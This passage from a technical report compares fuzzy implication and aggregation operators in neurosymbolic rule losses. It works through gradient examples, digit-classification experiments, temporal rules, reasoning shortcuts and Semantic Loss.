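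| Łukasiewicz | S and R | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 if a > c, else 0 | 1 if a > c, else 0 |
| Gödel | R, from the minimum | 1 if a ≤ c, else c | 1 if a > c, else 0 | 0 |
| Goguen | R, from the product | 1 if a ≤ c, else c/a | 1/a if a > c, else 0 | c/a² if a > c, else 0 |

In ordinary logic, the rule "if a, then c" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not c, then not a". A fuzzy implication preserves this equivalence if I(a, c) = I(1 − c, 1 − a), a property called contrapositive symmetry. Every S-implication has it, because "or" gives the same result in either order. Łukasiewicz's implication has it too, but the other two R-implications in the table don't. With Gödel's, when a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the rule has a truth value of 0.2 and its contrapositive 0.1. R-implications do have the advantage that "if a, then a" is always completely true, whereas Reichenbach's implication gives that statement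 a truth value of only 0.75 when a is 0.5.

If an implication function has contrapositive symmetry, its derivative with respect to c at (a, c) equals the negative of its derivative with respect to a at (1 − c, 1 − a). The function itself therefore favours neither modus ponens nor modus tollens, and any preference in the total gradient comes from the values of a and c that the network outputs.

### Where the derivatives go wrong

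The next table applies the formulas to three objects. Each cell gives the push that raises Black, followed by the pull that lowers Raven.

| Implication | Raven 0.9, Black 0.2 | Raven 0.1, Black 0 | Raven 0.499, Black 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.499 and 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gödel | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
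| Goguen | 1.11 and 0.25 | 10 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Gödel's implication never lowers the antecedent, so for the second object, which is almost certainly neither a raven nor black, it only raises Black. Goguen's implication is worse in this case because its gradient with respect to Black is 1/a, where a is the truth value of Raven, so it grows as the object looks less like a raven. That reverses modus ponens, in which confidence in the antecedent justifies raising the consequent.

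The third object shows a fault of every R-implication. When a is at most c, as in half of all possible pairs, the rule counts as completely true and both derivatives are zero. The object's values of 0.499 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" are about as uncertain as possible, yet the rule provides no learning signal. For exponents above 1, the derivatives of the Yager family's R-implication also grow without limit as a falls toward c from above, which makes training unstable.

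Whether the flat region does harm depends on the task. *NASP-T* (2025), a system that classifies aviation safety reports, uses Łukasiewicz's implication for rules such as "an engine failure leads to an emergency landing". Its penalty is max(0, a − c), where a is the output for the premise and c the output for the consequence, so the penalty is zero once c reaches a. If the outputs are probabilities and the rule has no exceptions, the rule requires only that the consequence be at least as probable as the premise. The flat region matters more when the rule is meant to supply labels missing from the data.

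The Kleene-Dienes implication has no flat region, but like the "or" it comes from, it is single-passing, so its gradient adjusts the truth value of either the "if" part or the "then" part, but not both. Any correction from Łukasiewicz's implication adjusts both values equally, as if both were wrong.

Van Krieken and colleagues measured how often such corrections were right. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, using labels for only 1% of the images and rules such as "if x and y are both zeros, they show the same digit". They held back the other labels so they could check the direction of each gradient.

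| Implication | Share of the gradient that raises consequents | Correct share of it | Correct share of the gradient that lowers antecedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| Reichenbach | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Gödel | 100% | 7% | none to check |
| Goguen | 86% | 1% | 97% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because two random digits are both zeros only about once in a hundred pairs, so always lowering that antecedent would be right about 99% of the time. Raising consequents is harder, and the two S-implications that aren't also R-implications did far better at it than the rest. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) also found that the Gödel and Goguen implications performed badly on other image data, and attribute this to the same faults in their derivatives.

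### Reichenbach's implication at 0.6 and 0.5

The derivatives of the Reichenbach implication closely resemble modus ponens and modus tollens. The truer the antecedent, the more strongly the gradient raises the consequent, and the falser the consequent, the more strongly it lowers the antecedent. Even so, combining the two effects can lead to a strange result.

Take a value of 0.6 for Raven and 0.5 for Black. The rule's truth value is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. If gradient ascent acts directly on the two values in very small steps, they change at these rates:

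da/dt = −(1 − c) and dc/dt = a

The quantity a² − (1 − c)² then stays constant, because its rate of change is −2a(1 − c) + 2(1 − c)a = 0. It starts at 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The rule becomes completely true when c reaches 1, where a² = 0.11 and a is about 0.33. Black is now certain, but it was raised only because the object seemed to be a raven, and Raven has fallen to 0.33.

By symmetry, a start of 0.5 for Raven and 0.4 for Black has the opposite outcome. Raven falls to 0 and Black ends at about 0.67, so the network now leans toward "black" for an object it had judged more likely not to be. A difference of 0.1 in each starting value decides which statement becomes certain. In general, Black reaches 1 if a + c starts above 1, and Raven reaches 0 if it starts below. (In a real network the updates also pass through the sigmoid and the shared parameters, so the path will differ.)

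Łukasiewicz's implication would move the original pair to 0.55 and 0.55 and stop, leaving both questions undecided. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) describes a similar contrast between versions of "or", where the product and Gödel versions push a network toward choosing one way to satisfy a rule, while Łukasiewicz's doesn't.

### The pull from objects that already satisfy the rule

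Reichenbach's implication has a second weakness, which appears only when many objects share a loss. An object that is clearly neither a raven nor black satisfies the rule, so it should need no correction. But when a and c are both 0, the gradient for Raven has magnitude 1, its maximum. Any S-implication gives the same gradient at this point, since S(1 − a, 0) is always 1 − a. When a and c are both 1, the gradient for Black is also 1, although the object is already a black raven.

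For example, in a batch with 990 irrelevant objects at a = c = 0.01 and ten clear violations at a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the irrelevant objects pull Raven down with a total strength of 980, while the violations push Black up with a total strength of 9. Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid, which is small for outputs near 0, reduces these totals to 9.7 and 0.8, so the irrelevant objects still contribute twelve times as much.

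The aggregator can help by rescaling the derivative for each grounding. Log-product aggregation divides the derivative by the grounding's truth value. This strengthens the signal from violations, and the totals become 9.8 and 4.3, but the derivative at the corner doesn't change because the truth value there is 1. The mean error with p = 2 multiplies the derivative by 1 minus the grounding's truth value, so the derivative is zero at both corners.

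### Sigmoidal implications

Van Krieken and colleagues also proposed changing the implication itself. Their idea is to pass its truth value through an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends, so that a rule that is almost true produces little gradient. The sigmoid σ has the right shape. Applying it to s · (I + b₀) selects a stretch of the curve, but the results don't run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the value at I = 0 and dividing by the total rise fixes that:

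σ_I = (σ(s(I + b₀)) − σ(s · b₀)) / (σ(s(1 + b₀)) − σ(s · b₀))

The result is 0 when I is 0 and 1 when I is 1, so it is still a fuzzy implication, and it keeps contrapositive symmetry if I has it. By the chain rule, both of the original derivatives are multiplied by the slope of the new curve:

∂σ_I/∂I = s · σ(s(I + b₀)) · (1 − σ(s(I + b₀))) / (σ(s(1 + b₀)) − σ(s · b₀))

The parameter s sets how sharp the S-shaped curve is. When s is close to 0, the curve is almost a straight line and gives back the original implication. As s becomes very large, the curve flattens everywhere except in a narrow, steep band. The slope is greatest at I = −b₀, so b₀ sets the band's position. With b₀ = −½ the band is in the middle, and a larger b₀ moves it toward lower truth values. Van Krieken and colleagues got their best results by applying the curve to Reichenbach's implication with s = 9 and b₀ = −½.

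The table shows the factor that multiplies both Reichenbach derivatives under those settings, with and without the logarithm.

| Raven and Black | Reichenbach truth value | Sigmoidal | Logarithm only | Sigmoidal and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

At the corner where neither statement is true, the pull on Raven falls to a tenth of its former strength. The curve is also flat at the bottom, so on its own it weakens the correction of clear violations, but the logarithm more than offsets this. With both the curve and the logarithm, the 990 irrelevant objects in the earlier batch exert a total pull of about 1.1, and the ten violations exert a total push of about 8.5.

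The sigmoidal curve changes how much each object counts, but for a single object it does not affect the choice between Raven and Black. It multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, so a² − (1 − c)² remains constant and the pair 0.6 and 0.5 still ends at 0.33 and 1.

### Later work on the imbalance

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, are more critical of lowering the antecedent. They regard it as a shortcut, since a network can satisfy every rule about ravens by never classifying anything as a raven, and they call this tendency implication bias. In a small demonstration, they used objects with one of four colours and one of four shapes, where all the blue objects were circles. The network had labels only for shapes, plus the single rule "if blue, then circle" with Reichenbach's implication. It classified the colours correctly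 at first, but training on the rule made it stop classifying anything as blue. With the converse rule, "if circle, then blue", it even got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

He et al. prove that sigmoidal implications have the bias too. Their definition considers only whether the derivative lowers a small antecedent, not how strongly, so an implication that weakens this effect tenfold is still biased. Their remedy gives less weight to groundings with a low loss. One version ignores losses below a threshold, another squares every loss, and a third squares only those below the threshold. If the loss is 1 − I, squaring it reduces the gradient for an object at a = c = 0.01 from 0.99 to about 0.02. Like the sigmoidal curve, this changes how much each object counts, but not the balance between lowering its antecedent and raising its consequent.

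They tested the remedy on pictures arranged as sums, with a hundred rules that give the digits of each answer. When ordinary photographs stood in for digits and each class had one labelled picture, accuracy was 19% with the Reichenbach loss and 86% with the squared version. The benefit nearly disappeared with rules like "sharks are fish": with ten labelled pictures per class, the best version scored 45.6%, compared with 45.2% for a network that used no rules. They point out that such rules are less informative, because knowing that something is a fish doesn't reveal which fish it is.

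Gödel's implication gives the antecedent no gradient and otherwise has the same derivatives as Łukasiewicz's, yet it performed much worse in the digit experiments. Van Krieken's thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), concludes that removing the antecedent's derivatives doesn't seem to be the solution, perhaps because they are usually correct. When the network trained on only one kind of rule, rules with the digits in the antecedent helped slightly more than rules with the digits in the consequent, even though the antecedent rules could never supply a new positive example of a digit.

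Another option is to weaken the pull on the antecedent without removing it. Flügel, Glauer and colleagues (2024), in *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification*, classified molecules with 19,308 rules of the form "every A is a B". Class A is always the smaller class in such a rule, so a network can cheaply avoid violations by never predicting it. Their balanced loss replaces Reichenbach's loss, a · (1 − c), with approximately

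a^(1/k) · (1 − c)ᵏ

For a complete violation, with a = 1 and c = 0, the pull on a is about 1/k and the push on c is k. They used k = 2, which makes the push on c about four times as strong as the pull on a. (The full formula adds a small constant to a, because the slope of a^(1/k) is infinite at 0.)

All their rule losses reduced violations about a hundredfold, but the ordinary ones also made the network worse on small classes. On a score that counts every class equally, where 1 is perfect, the network without rules averaged 0.65, the Reichenbach loss 0.59 and the balanced loss 0.64. These averages cover only three runs each, and one balanced run scored just 0.60. The square root in the balanced loss is also steep where a and c are both near 0, so with their constant of 0.01 the pull on a is about 5.5 instead of 1. The balanced loss therefore pulls harder on objects to which the rule doesn't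 apply, even though it favours the consequent in clear violations.

Flinkow and colleagues tried a variant with the opposite pattern, squaring a and c before applying Reichenbach's implication and taking the square root of the result, which gives √(1 − a² + a²c²). At a = c = 0 both derivatives are zero, so irrelevant objects contribute almost nothing to the gradient. For a clear violation at a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the derivative is −2.0 with respect to a and 0.18 with respect to c. On a standard set of small photographs, this variant raised the share of cases that satisfied the rules from 80.5% to 90.7%, with slightly lower accuracy on the labels. The researchers tuned the weight of the rule loss separately for each implication, and warn that a poor weight can make a good implication do worse than Gödel's.

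## Training a network with a loss built from rules

A rule loss combines the operators for "and", "or", "if–then" and "for all" into one number that measures how far the network's outputs break the rules. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of objects, labelled or not, and run the network on them. Its outputs are the truth values of the atoms.
2. Ground each rule by putting every object in the batch, or every pair of objects, in place of the variables.
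3. Compute the truth value of each grounding.
4. Aggregate the groundings of each rule into one truth value.
5. Add the weighted rule loss to the loss on the labelled examples, and backpropagate the total.

For the rule loss, van Krieken and colleagues take minus the sum of the rules' truth values, so with k rules the objective is:

total loss = loss on labelled examples − w · (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ)

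The gradient is the same as with a penalty of w · (1 − t) for each rule, since the two differ only by a constant.

Grounding on a batch keeps the computation manageable. A batch of 64 images gives 4,096 groundings of a rule with two variables, while a full data set of 60,000 images would give 3.6 billion. However, a rule's truth value then describes only the batch and changes from one batch to the next. This affects "there exists" more than "for all", because the object that makes the statement true may be missing from the batch. For the rule "every digit has another digit with which it adds up to 9", about 1.2% of random batches of 64 contain a digit but not the one that would bring the sum to 9.

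In the 2020 version of Logic Tensor Networks, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez, Serafini and Spranger added two ways to leave out useless groundings. A guarded quantifier limits a rule to objects that meet a condition, such as being under ten years old. Diagonal quantification matches two lists item by item, so k images and their k labels give k groundings instead of k².

### The chair, the cushion and the armrest

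The picture with two objects from the start of the report is small enough to follow one step by hand. The rule is that anything that is part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest:

for all x and y: chair(x) ∧ partOf(y, x) → cushion(y) ∨ armrest(y)

With product operators and Reichenbach's implication, each grounding has the truth value

1 − chair(x) · partOf(y, x) · (1 − cushion(y)) · (1 − armrest(y))

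With two objects, the rule has four groundings. When x is the first object and y the second, the value is 1 − 0.9 · 0.95 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.615. The other three values are all above 0.996, because the network assigns truth values near 0 to either object being part of itself and to the first being part of the second. Multiplying the four values gives the rule a truth value of 0.612.

The table shows the most important derivatives of that truth value. The last column gives each derivative multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, assuming each output has its own sigmoid.

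| Statement | Network's value | Derivative | Derivative for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second object is a cushion | 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| The second object is an armrest | 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.04 |
| The first object is a chair | 0.9 | −0.426 | −0.04 |
| The second object is part of the first | 0.95 | −0.403 | −0.02 |
| The first object is part of itself | 0.001 | −0.498 | −0.0005 |

(Van Krieken and colleagues print these as derivatives of the loss, but the signs are those of the truth value. The derivatives of the loss have the opposite signs.)

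The largest derivative belongs to "cushion". The second-largest, in the last row, acts to lower the truth value of a statement to which the network already gives a low truth value. This derivative comes from groundings that already satisfy the rule, and the sigmoid removes nearly all of it. One gradient descent step of size 1 on the logits raises "cushion" from 0.50 to 0.55, changes the other outputs by less than 0.005, and raises the truth value of the rule to 0.65.

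The rule treats cushions and armrests the same. The derivative for "cushion" is larger only because the network already scored it higher, so if the object were really an armrest, the same step would reinforce the mistake.

### Semantic-Based Regularization and Logic Tensor Networks

Both of these older systems fit the recipe above. Semantic-Based Regularization adds the rules as penalties to an ordinary loss on the labelled examples. The original version trained kernel machines, which classify an object by its similarity to training examples. It used R-implications and computed "for all" as an average.

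Logic Tensor Networks have no separate loss for the labels. A label is just another formula, such as nine(image2), and training looks for the parameters θ that make the whole collection of formulas as true as possible:

θ* = the θ that maximizes SatAgg(t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

SatAgg is another aggregator, but it combines formulas instead of groundings. Besides the weights of a classifier, the parameters can include the weights of networks that represent predicates and functions, and vectors that represent objects without features.

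In their smokers example, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez, Serafini and Spranger give each of fourteen people a trainable vector. The people are in groups of eight and six, and the data include who has cancer only for the first group. All the facts and rules go into one objective, although some contradict each other. For example, one person smokes but does not have cancer, which contradicts the rule that smoking causes cancer. After training, the system can evaluate formulas that were not in the objective. It gives "everyone with cancer smokes" a truth value of 0.96 and "if either of two people has cancer, they are friends" a truth value of 0.22.

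Treating labels as formulas makes their influence depend on how many rules there are. With 21 rules and a single formula for all the labels, a plain average gives the labels 1/22 of the weight in the objective. The object-recognition failure described earlier, where the network named only 1.9% of the objects correctly, came from mixing labels and rules in this way. Giving the labels a separate loss with its own weight avoids this problem but adds one more number to tune. Logic Tensor Networks allow a different exponent p for each formula, so a rule with many exceptions can have a low p and a strict one a high p.

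The two systems' usual operators also produce different corrections. The next table repeats the chair example for both systems. For Semantic-Based Regularization, it uses Łukasiewicz operators and a plain average, which is one of the combinations that system allows. For the newer Logic Tensor Networks, it uses their product operators and mean error (p = 2).

| Statement | Łukasiewicz, average | Product, mean error |
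|---|---|---|
| The second object is a cushion | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| The second object is an armrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| The first object is a chair | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| The second object is part of the first | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| The first object is part of itself | 0 | −0.001 |

Both versions barely change the satisfied groundings. But the Łukasiewicz version raises the network's score for "armrest" as much as its score for "cushion", although one score is five times the other.

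### Handwritten digits with 1% of the labels

The digit experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, is the most thorough comparison of operators in a rule loss. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for about 600 of the training images. A small convolutional network classified single digits, and a second part of the network evaluated pairs of digits.

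There were two sets of rules. The first concerns a predicate "same digit", with 21 rules in all:

- If x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit (and likewise for one to nine).
- If x is a zero and x and y are the same digit, then y is a zero (and likewise for one to nine).
- If x is the same digit as y, then y is the same digit as x.

The second set of rules uses a predicate "sum to 9". Under these rules, every digit has a partner with which it sums to 9, and two digits that sum to 9 must form one of ten ordered pairs, such as zero and nine or one and eight. The network also learned the two pair predicates directly from labelled pairs.

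Without rules, the network classified 95.2% of the test digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The next table gives the accuracy when all the operators come from the same t-norm and the implication is the S-implication.

| Operators | "Same digit" | "Sum to 9" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Product (with logarithm) | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6% | 95.5% |
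| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7% | 95.2% |
| Nilpotent minimum | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Only the product operators are clearly better than training without rules. Several of the 95.2% entries come from networks that trained on their labels alone, because the gradient of "for all" was zero throughout the run. This happened with the nilpotent minimum, and with Yager with p = 2 on the second set. Łukasiewicz operators fell slightly below the baseline on the first set and had no gradient on the second. The product runs also used a rule weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

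R-implications did worse. With product operators, replacing Reichenbach's implication by Goguen's lowered accuracy on the first set from 96.5% to 94.8%.

Van Krieken and colleagues then gave up on consistency and chose each operator separately. Their mixture had the log-product for "for all", a generalized mean for "there exists", Yager operators for "and" and "or", and the sigmoidal version of Reichenbach's implication. From there they changed one piece at a time:

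- "For all" mattered a great deal. The log-product gave 96.3% and the mean error with p = 2 gave 96.2%, but the minimum gave 86.6% and Łukasiewicz's version 78.2%.
- For "there exists", the generalized mean with p = 1.5 gave 96.9% and the maximum 95.3%.
- Among implications, Reichenbach's gave 96.3% with or without the sigmoidal curve, Łukasiewicz's 96.0%, Goguen's 93.6% and Gödel's 90.5%.
- For "and" and "or", Yager with p = 1.5 and Łukasiewicz both gave 97.0%, while Gödel and product both collapsed to about 20%.

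The last item casts doubt on any general ranking of operators, because how well an operator works depends on its position in the formula and on the operators around it. The product "and" and "or" did well on the same "sum to 9" rules when everything around them was also product-based. Łukasiewicz's operators were useless over thousands of groundings but among the best inside a single rule, where there are few inputs and training is less likely to get stuck in the flat region.

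The best results came from also replacing Adam, the optimizer in the runs above, with plain stochastic gradient descent. The mixture then reached 97.3% accuracy with the first set of rules, 97.7% with the second, and 98.0% with both. The share of misclassified digits fell from 4.8% to 2.0%, though part of that may be due to the optimizer. A drawback of the mixture is that formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic no longer get the same truth value, so rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can change what the network learns from it.

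Training with rules took 1 hour and 52 minutes, compared with 35 minutes without them. Ladder Networks, which use no rules and learn from unlabelled images by removing noise, had already beaten the 98.0% result with few labels, reaching 98.9% with 100 labelled images and 99.2% with 1,000. Van Krieken and colleagues say they wanted to see how the operators behave, not to beat such methods. Still, the experiment gives little reason to write rules for a task where generic semi-supervised learning works.

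### Rules about time

Rules help more when the concepts have no labels at all. In *Time to Reason*, the August 2026 work by Andreoni and colleagues described earlier, only whole sequences of images had labels.

The rules use temporal logic operators. "Always" is a "for all" over the remaining time steps, and "eventually" is a "there exists" over them, so they need no new mathematics. For example, the rule "whenever A occurs, B eventually follows" (B may occur at the same step) can be applied to a sequence of three images. The network gives A the values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, and B the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7.

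With Gödel operators, the rule has a truth value of 0.7, and the whole gradient goes to B in the third image. With product operators, the value is 0.78, and all the outputs get some gradient. With Łukasiewicz operators, the three values of B add up to more than 1, so "eventually B" is fully true at the first step and the whole rule has a truth value of 1. If the sequence breaks the rule, the error is as large as possible, but the gradient is zero.

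Here the rule's truth value is the model's prediction of whether a sequence obeys the rule, and an ordinary classification loss compares that prediction with the label. The rule therefore stays in the model after training. This is not strictly the kind of rule loss described so far, because Semantic-Based Regularization and Logic Tensor Networks assume that the rules hold and train the network to raise their truth values. Gradients pass through the logic in the same way in both cases.

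The tests used three parallel streams of images, either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, with sequences of 2 to 10 steps and up to four rules at once. Each rule added two classes of image, and every result is an average over ten runs. Andreoni and colleagues used product operators in the comparisons with other systems because these had worked best with several rules. T-ILR, a 2025 system from the same group, uses Gödel operators and performed far worse. Networks without any logic learned almost nothing about the images.

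The two main competing methods turn the rules into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the sequence step by step. One evaluates the automaton with fuzzy operators and the other with exact probabilities. The table compares image accuracy and the time spent on the logic per pass through the training data, on handwritten digits with eight classes.

| Test | Direct fuzzy evaluation | Fuzzy automaton | Probabilistic automaton |
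|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules of the type "B follows A" | 92.7%, 0.05 s | 91.5%, 1.97 s | 88.4%, 5.08 s |
| Four rules of the type "A comes before B" | 92.7%, 0.07 s | 92.7%, 4.86 s | 92.7%, 10.38 s |
| Sequences of 200 steps | 95.6%, 1.57 s | 92.2%, 23.84 s | 95.0%, 32.58 s |

In most other settings the three methods were about equally accurate, so the advantage of direct evaluation is mainly speed. An automaton can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula, while the computation needed for direct evaluation grows only in proportion to that length. However, the sequences were synthetic, and the rules combined simple templates without deep nesting.

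The October 2026 work on games by Andreoni and colleagues uses a rule loss in the strict sense, the average of −ln t over rules that hold in every game. In the harder game, an agent on a grid of 9 by 15 cells must step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. The network had to learn which cells contain the agent, walls, lava and so on without any cell labels. The only labels for each recorded game were whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened.

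The network's F1 score, averaged over ten runs, was 1.00 with 200 or more recorded games and 0.98 with 50, where 1 means no false or missed detections. A probabilistic neurosymbolic model with the same rules and labels scored 0.78 even with 3,200 games. The rules described the game completely and the game had no randomness, so they gave the network far more knowledge than a rule such as "papers usually cite papers on their own topic" would.

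### Rules on new inputs

A network trained with a rule loss may still break the rules on new inputs. In tests by Flinkow and colleagues, almost one case in ten still broke the rules after training with the squared variant of Reichenbach's implication.

A network trained with a rule loss can still violate the rules, partly because this loss competes with the loss on the labels, and allowing some violations can improve the fit to the labels. Training also applies the rules to only some of the possible inputs. In the digit experiment, the longest runs had 70,000 steps with 4,096 pairs each, enough for at most 8% of the 3.5 billion pairs of unlabelled training images, and no batch contained the pairs formed by test images.

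Van Krieken and colleagues describe two lines of work that avoid evaluating the rules on every combination of objects. One uses gradient descent to find the inputs that break the rules most, called adversarial sets, and trains the network on those instead of on groundings that are already true. The other builds a loss that never iterates over objects and can still guarantee that a rule holds everywhere, but it handles only simple implications. Semantic-Based Regularization can also adjust the truth values at prediction time, which applies the rules again to each new input.

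Because Andreoni and colleagues kept using the rules of movement directly when planning in the games, they could also replace those rules without retraining the network. When they changed the game so that the door kept opening and closing, they swapped in new rules and still solved 94.9% of the test games, compared with 7.2% for a purely neural model.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy the rules by learning meanings for its concepts that nobody intended. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

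With the "sum to 9" rules, for example, a network that reads every 0 as a 9 and every 9 as a 0 gets as low a rule loss as a perfect network. It reads a true pair of 0 and 9 as 9 and 0, which also sums to 9. Much cruder readings work too, such as reading all the digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and all the others as 9.

A reading satisfies the rules whenever it assigns values that sum to 9 to the two digits of each true pair. There are five such pairs (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on). In each pair, the network can read the lower digit as any digit from 0 to 9, which then fixes the value of the other. That makes 10⁵ = 100,000 readings with a perfect score, and only one of them is right. Since the rule loss is the same for all of them, its gradient can't lead the network from a wrong reading to the right one.

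Additional rules eliminate many of the wrong readings. If the network also classifies "same digit" correctly, the rules of the first set prevent it from reading two different digits as the same one. This excludes the crude reading and leaves 3,840 of the 100,000 (5! ways to exchange the pairs, times 2⁵ ways to flip them). Labels are more effective, since five labelled images, one from each pair, exclude every reading but the correct one, provided that the network treats all images of a digit alike. Van Krieken and colleagues had about 600 labels, so they had no reason to worry about wrong readings.

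Without labels for the concepts, the problem is harder to notice. With eight classes, the Gödel version in *Time to Reason* classified 86.2% of the sequences correctly but only 19.9% of the images, where guessing would get 12.5%. Its accuracy on sequences was therefore very weak evidence that the network had learned the symbols.

Andreoni and colleagues found a related problem in the games. One of their rules is, roughly, that if the agent moves right and stays where it is, the next cell is a wall. A network can make this rule true everywhere by never detecting an agent. That breaks another rule, that there is always exactly one agent, so it isn't a full shortcut, but gradient descent can still get stuck there. They therefore block the gradient to the antecedent, so that the rule can change the network's predictions about walls but not about the agent. They also add a loss term that keeps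 truth values from settling near 0 or 1 too early in training.

The blocked gradient and the extra term were both necessary. In the two-room game, with 3,200 recorded games, the F1 score fell from 1.00 to 0.25 without the blocked gradient and to 0.63 without the extra term. More data didn't make up for the lack of a blocked gradient. In a simpler sliding game, the score without it was 0.76 with 50 recorded games and 0.30 with 3,200.

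This looks like the opposite of the digit result, where Gödel's implication, which never lowers the antecedent, performed worst. The difference is probably where each concept gets its information. The digit rules had unreliable consequents, and the network started with labels. In the games, people chose which concepts count as evidence in each rule, and "agent" is the consequent of other rules. Blocking changes to the antecedent seems safe only when something else in the objective constrains it.

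In the sliding game, every run that minimized the rule losses without the extra term learned the concepts perfectly, so those rules and labels seem to have ruled out shortcuts. Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker knowledge may allow shortcuts again. One simple check is to train several times from different starting points and compare the results, an approach adapted from how Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez, Serafini and Spranger test whether a statement follows from a set of formulas. If two networks satisfy the rules equally well but disagree about what counts as a 0, the rules don't determine the concept. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence because they may all have found the same shortcut, so testing against a small set of labelled concepts is still more reliable.

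## What fuzzy truth values get wrong, and logics designed for training

A network can also learn the wrong thing from a correct rule because of how the rule is written. In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A", but with the product t-norm, if A has a truth value of 0.5, "A and A" has a truth value of 0.25. A similar error can occur whenever an atom appears more than once in a formula.

For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be written as "A without B, or B without A" or as "A or B, but not both". The table gives fuzzy truth values when A and B are both 0.5, next to the probabilities for two independent events.

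| Formula | Probability | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A or not A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A without B, or B without A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0 |
| A or B, but not both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1 |

If A and B have truth values a and b, the probability that exactly one is true is a + b − 2ab. With product operators, the first wording of "exactly one" gives this probability minus ab(1 − a)(1 − b), and the second gives it plus the same amount. The error is never more than 1/16, but it can determine whether training raises or lowers a. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the derivative with respect to a is 0.05 for the first wording, −0.05 for the second and 0 for the exact probability.

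Łukasiewicz operators do much worse. The first wording has the truth value |a − b| and the second 1 − |a + b − 1|. If a network outputs 0.5 for both atoms, the rule is completely false under the first wording and completely true under the second. Gödel's operators give both wordings the same value for all a and b, but they fail on "A or not A", which should always be true.

No choice of operators fixes all of this. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.5. The probability of "A and B" is 0.5 if B is the same statement as A, 0 if B is "not A", and 0.25 if the two are independent. An operator receives the same inputs in all three cases, so it can be right in only one. The product operators are right when the atoms are independent and each appears only once in the formula. Each atom appears only once in the clause about Anna and Bob, but Smokes(Bob) appears in many clauses across the full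 set of groundings.

### Semantic Loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid the problem by not combining truth values one connective at a time. They treat each output of the network as the probability of an atom and compute the probability of the whole rule:

1. List every way to make the atoms true or false.
2. Keep the assignments that satisfy the rule.
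3. Find the probability of each one by multiplying pᵢ for every true atom and 1 − pᵢ for every false one.
4. Add up these probabilities and take minus the logarithm.

For "exactly one of A and B" at 0.5 and 0.5, two assignments satisfy the rule, each with a probability of 0.25. These sum to 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The rule's wording no longer matters, because equivalent rules have the same satisfying assignments. Xu and colleagues also prove that Semantic Loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets their axioms. One axiom is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss. Another is that the loss for a single atom is proportional to cross-entropy.

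Their main example is the rule that a picture belongs to exactly one class. With three classes, the loss is 0.67 for outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.20 for outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The rule therefore pushes the network to favour one class more confidently for each unlabelled picture. They also tried two fuzzy versions of the rule, in the style of Probabilistic Soft Logic, a system that uses Łukasiewicz operators. One version was always exactly 1 and the other was always within 0.01 of it, so the network learned nothing from either. This can happen when a classifier's outputs add up to 1, because Łukasiewicz's "or" over all the classes is then always 1, and so is "not both" for every pair of classes.

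With 100 labelled digits, Semantic Loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a penalty on uncertain predictions, which involves no logic, reached 96.3%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on the rule. A harder test gives better evidence for the method. A network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form a path between them. Adding the rule raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were completely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

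The drawback is the amount of computation required. n atoms have 2ⁿ possible assignments, which is over a trillion for 40 atoms. Adding up the probabilities of the satisfying assignments is called weighted model counting. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

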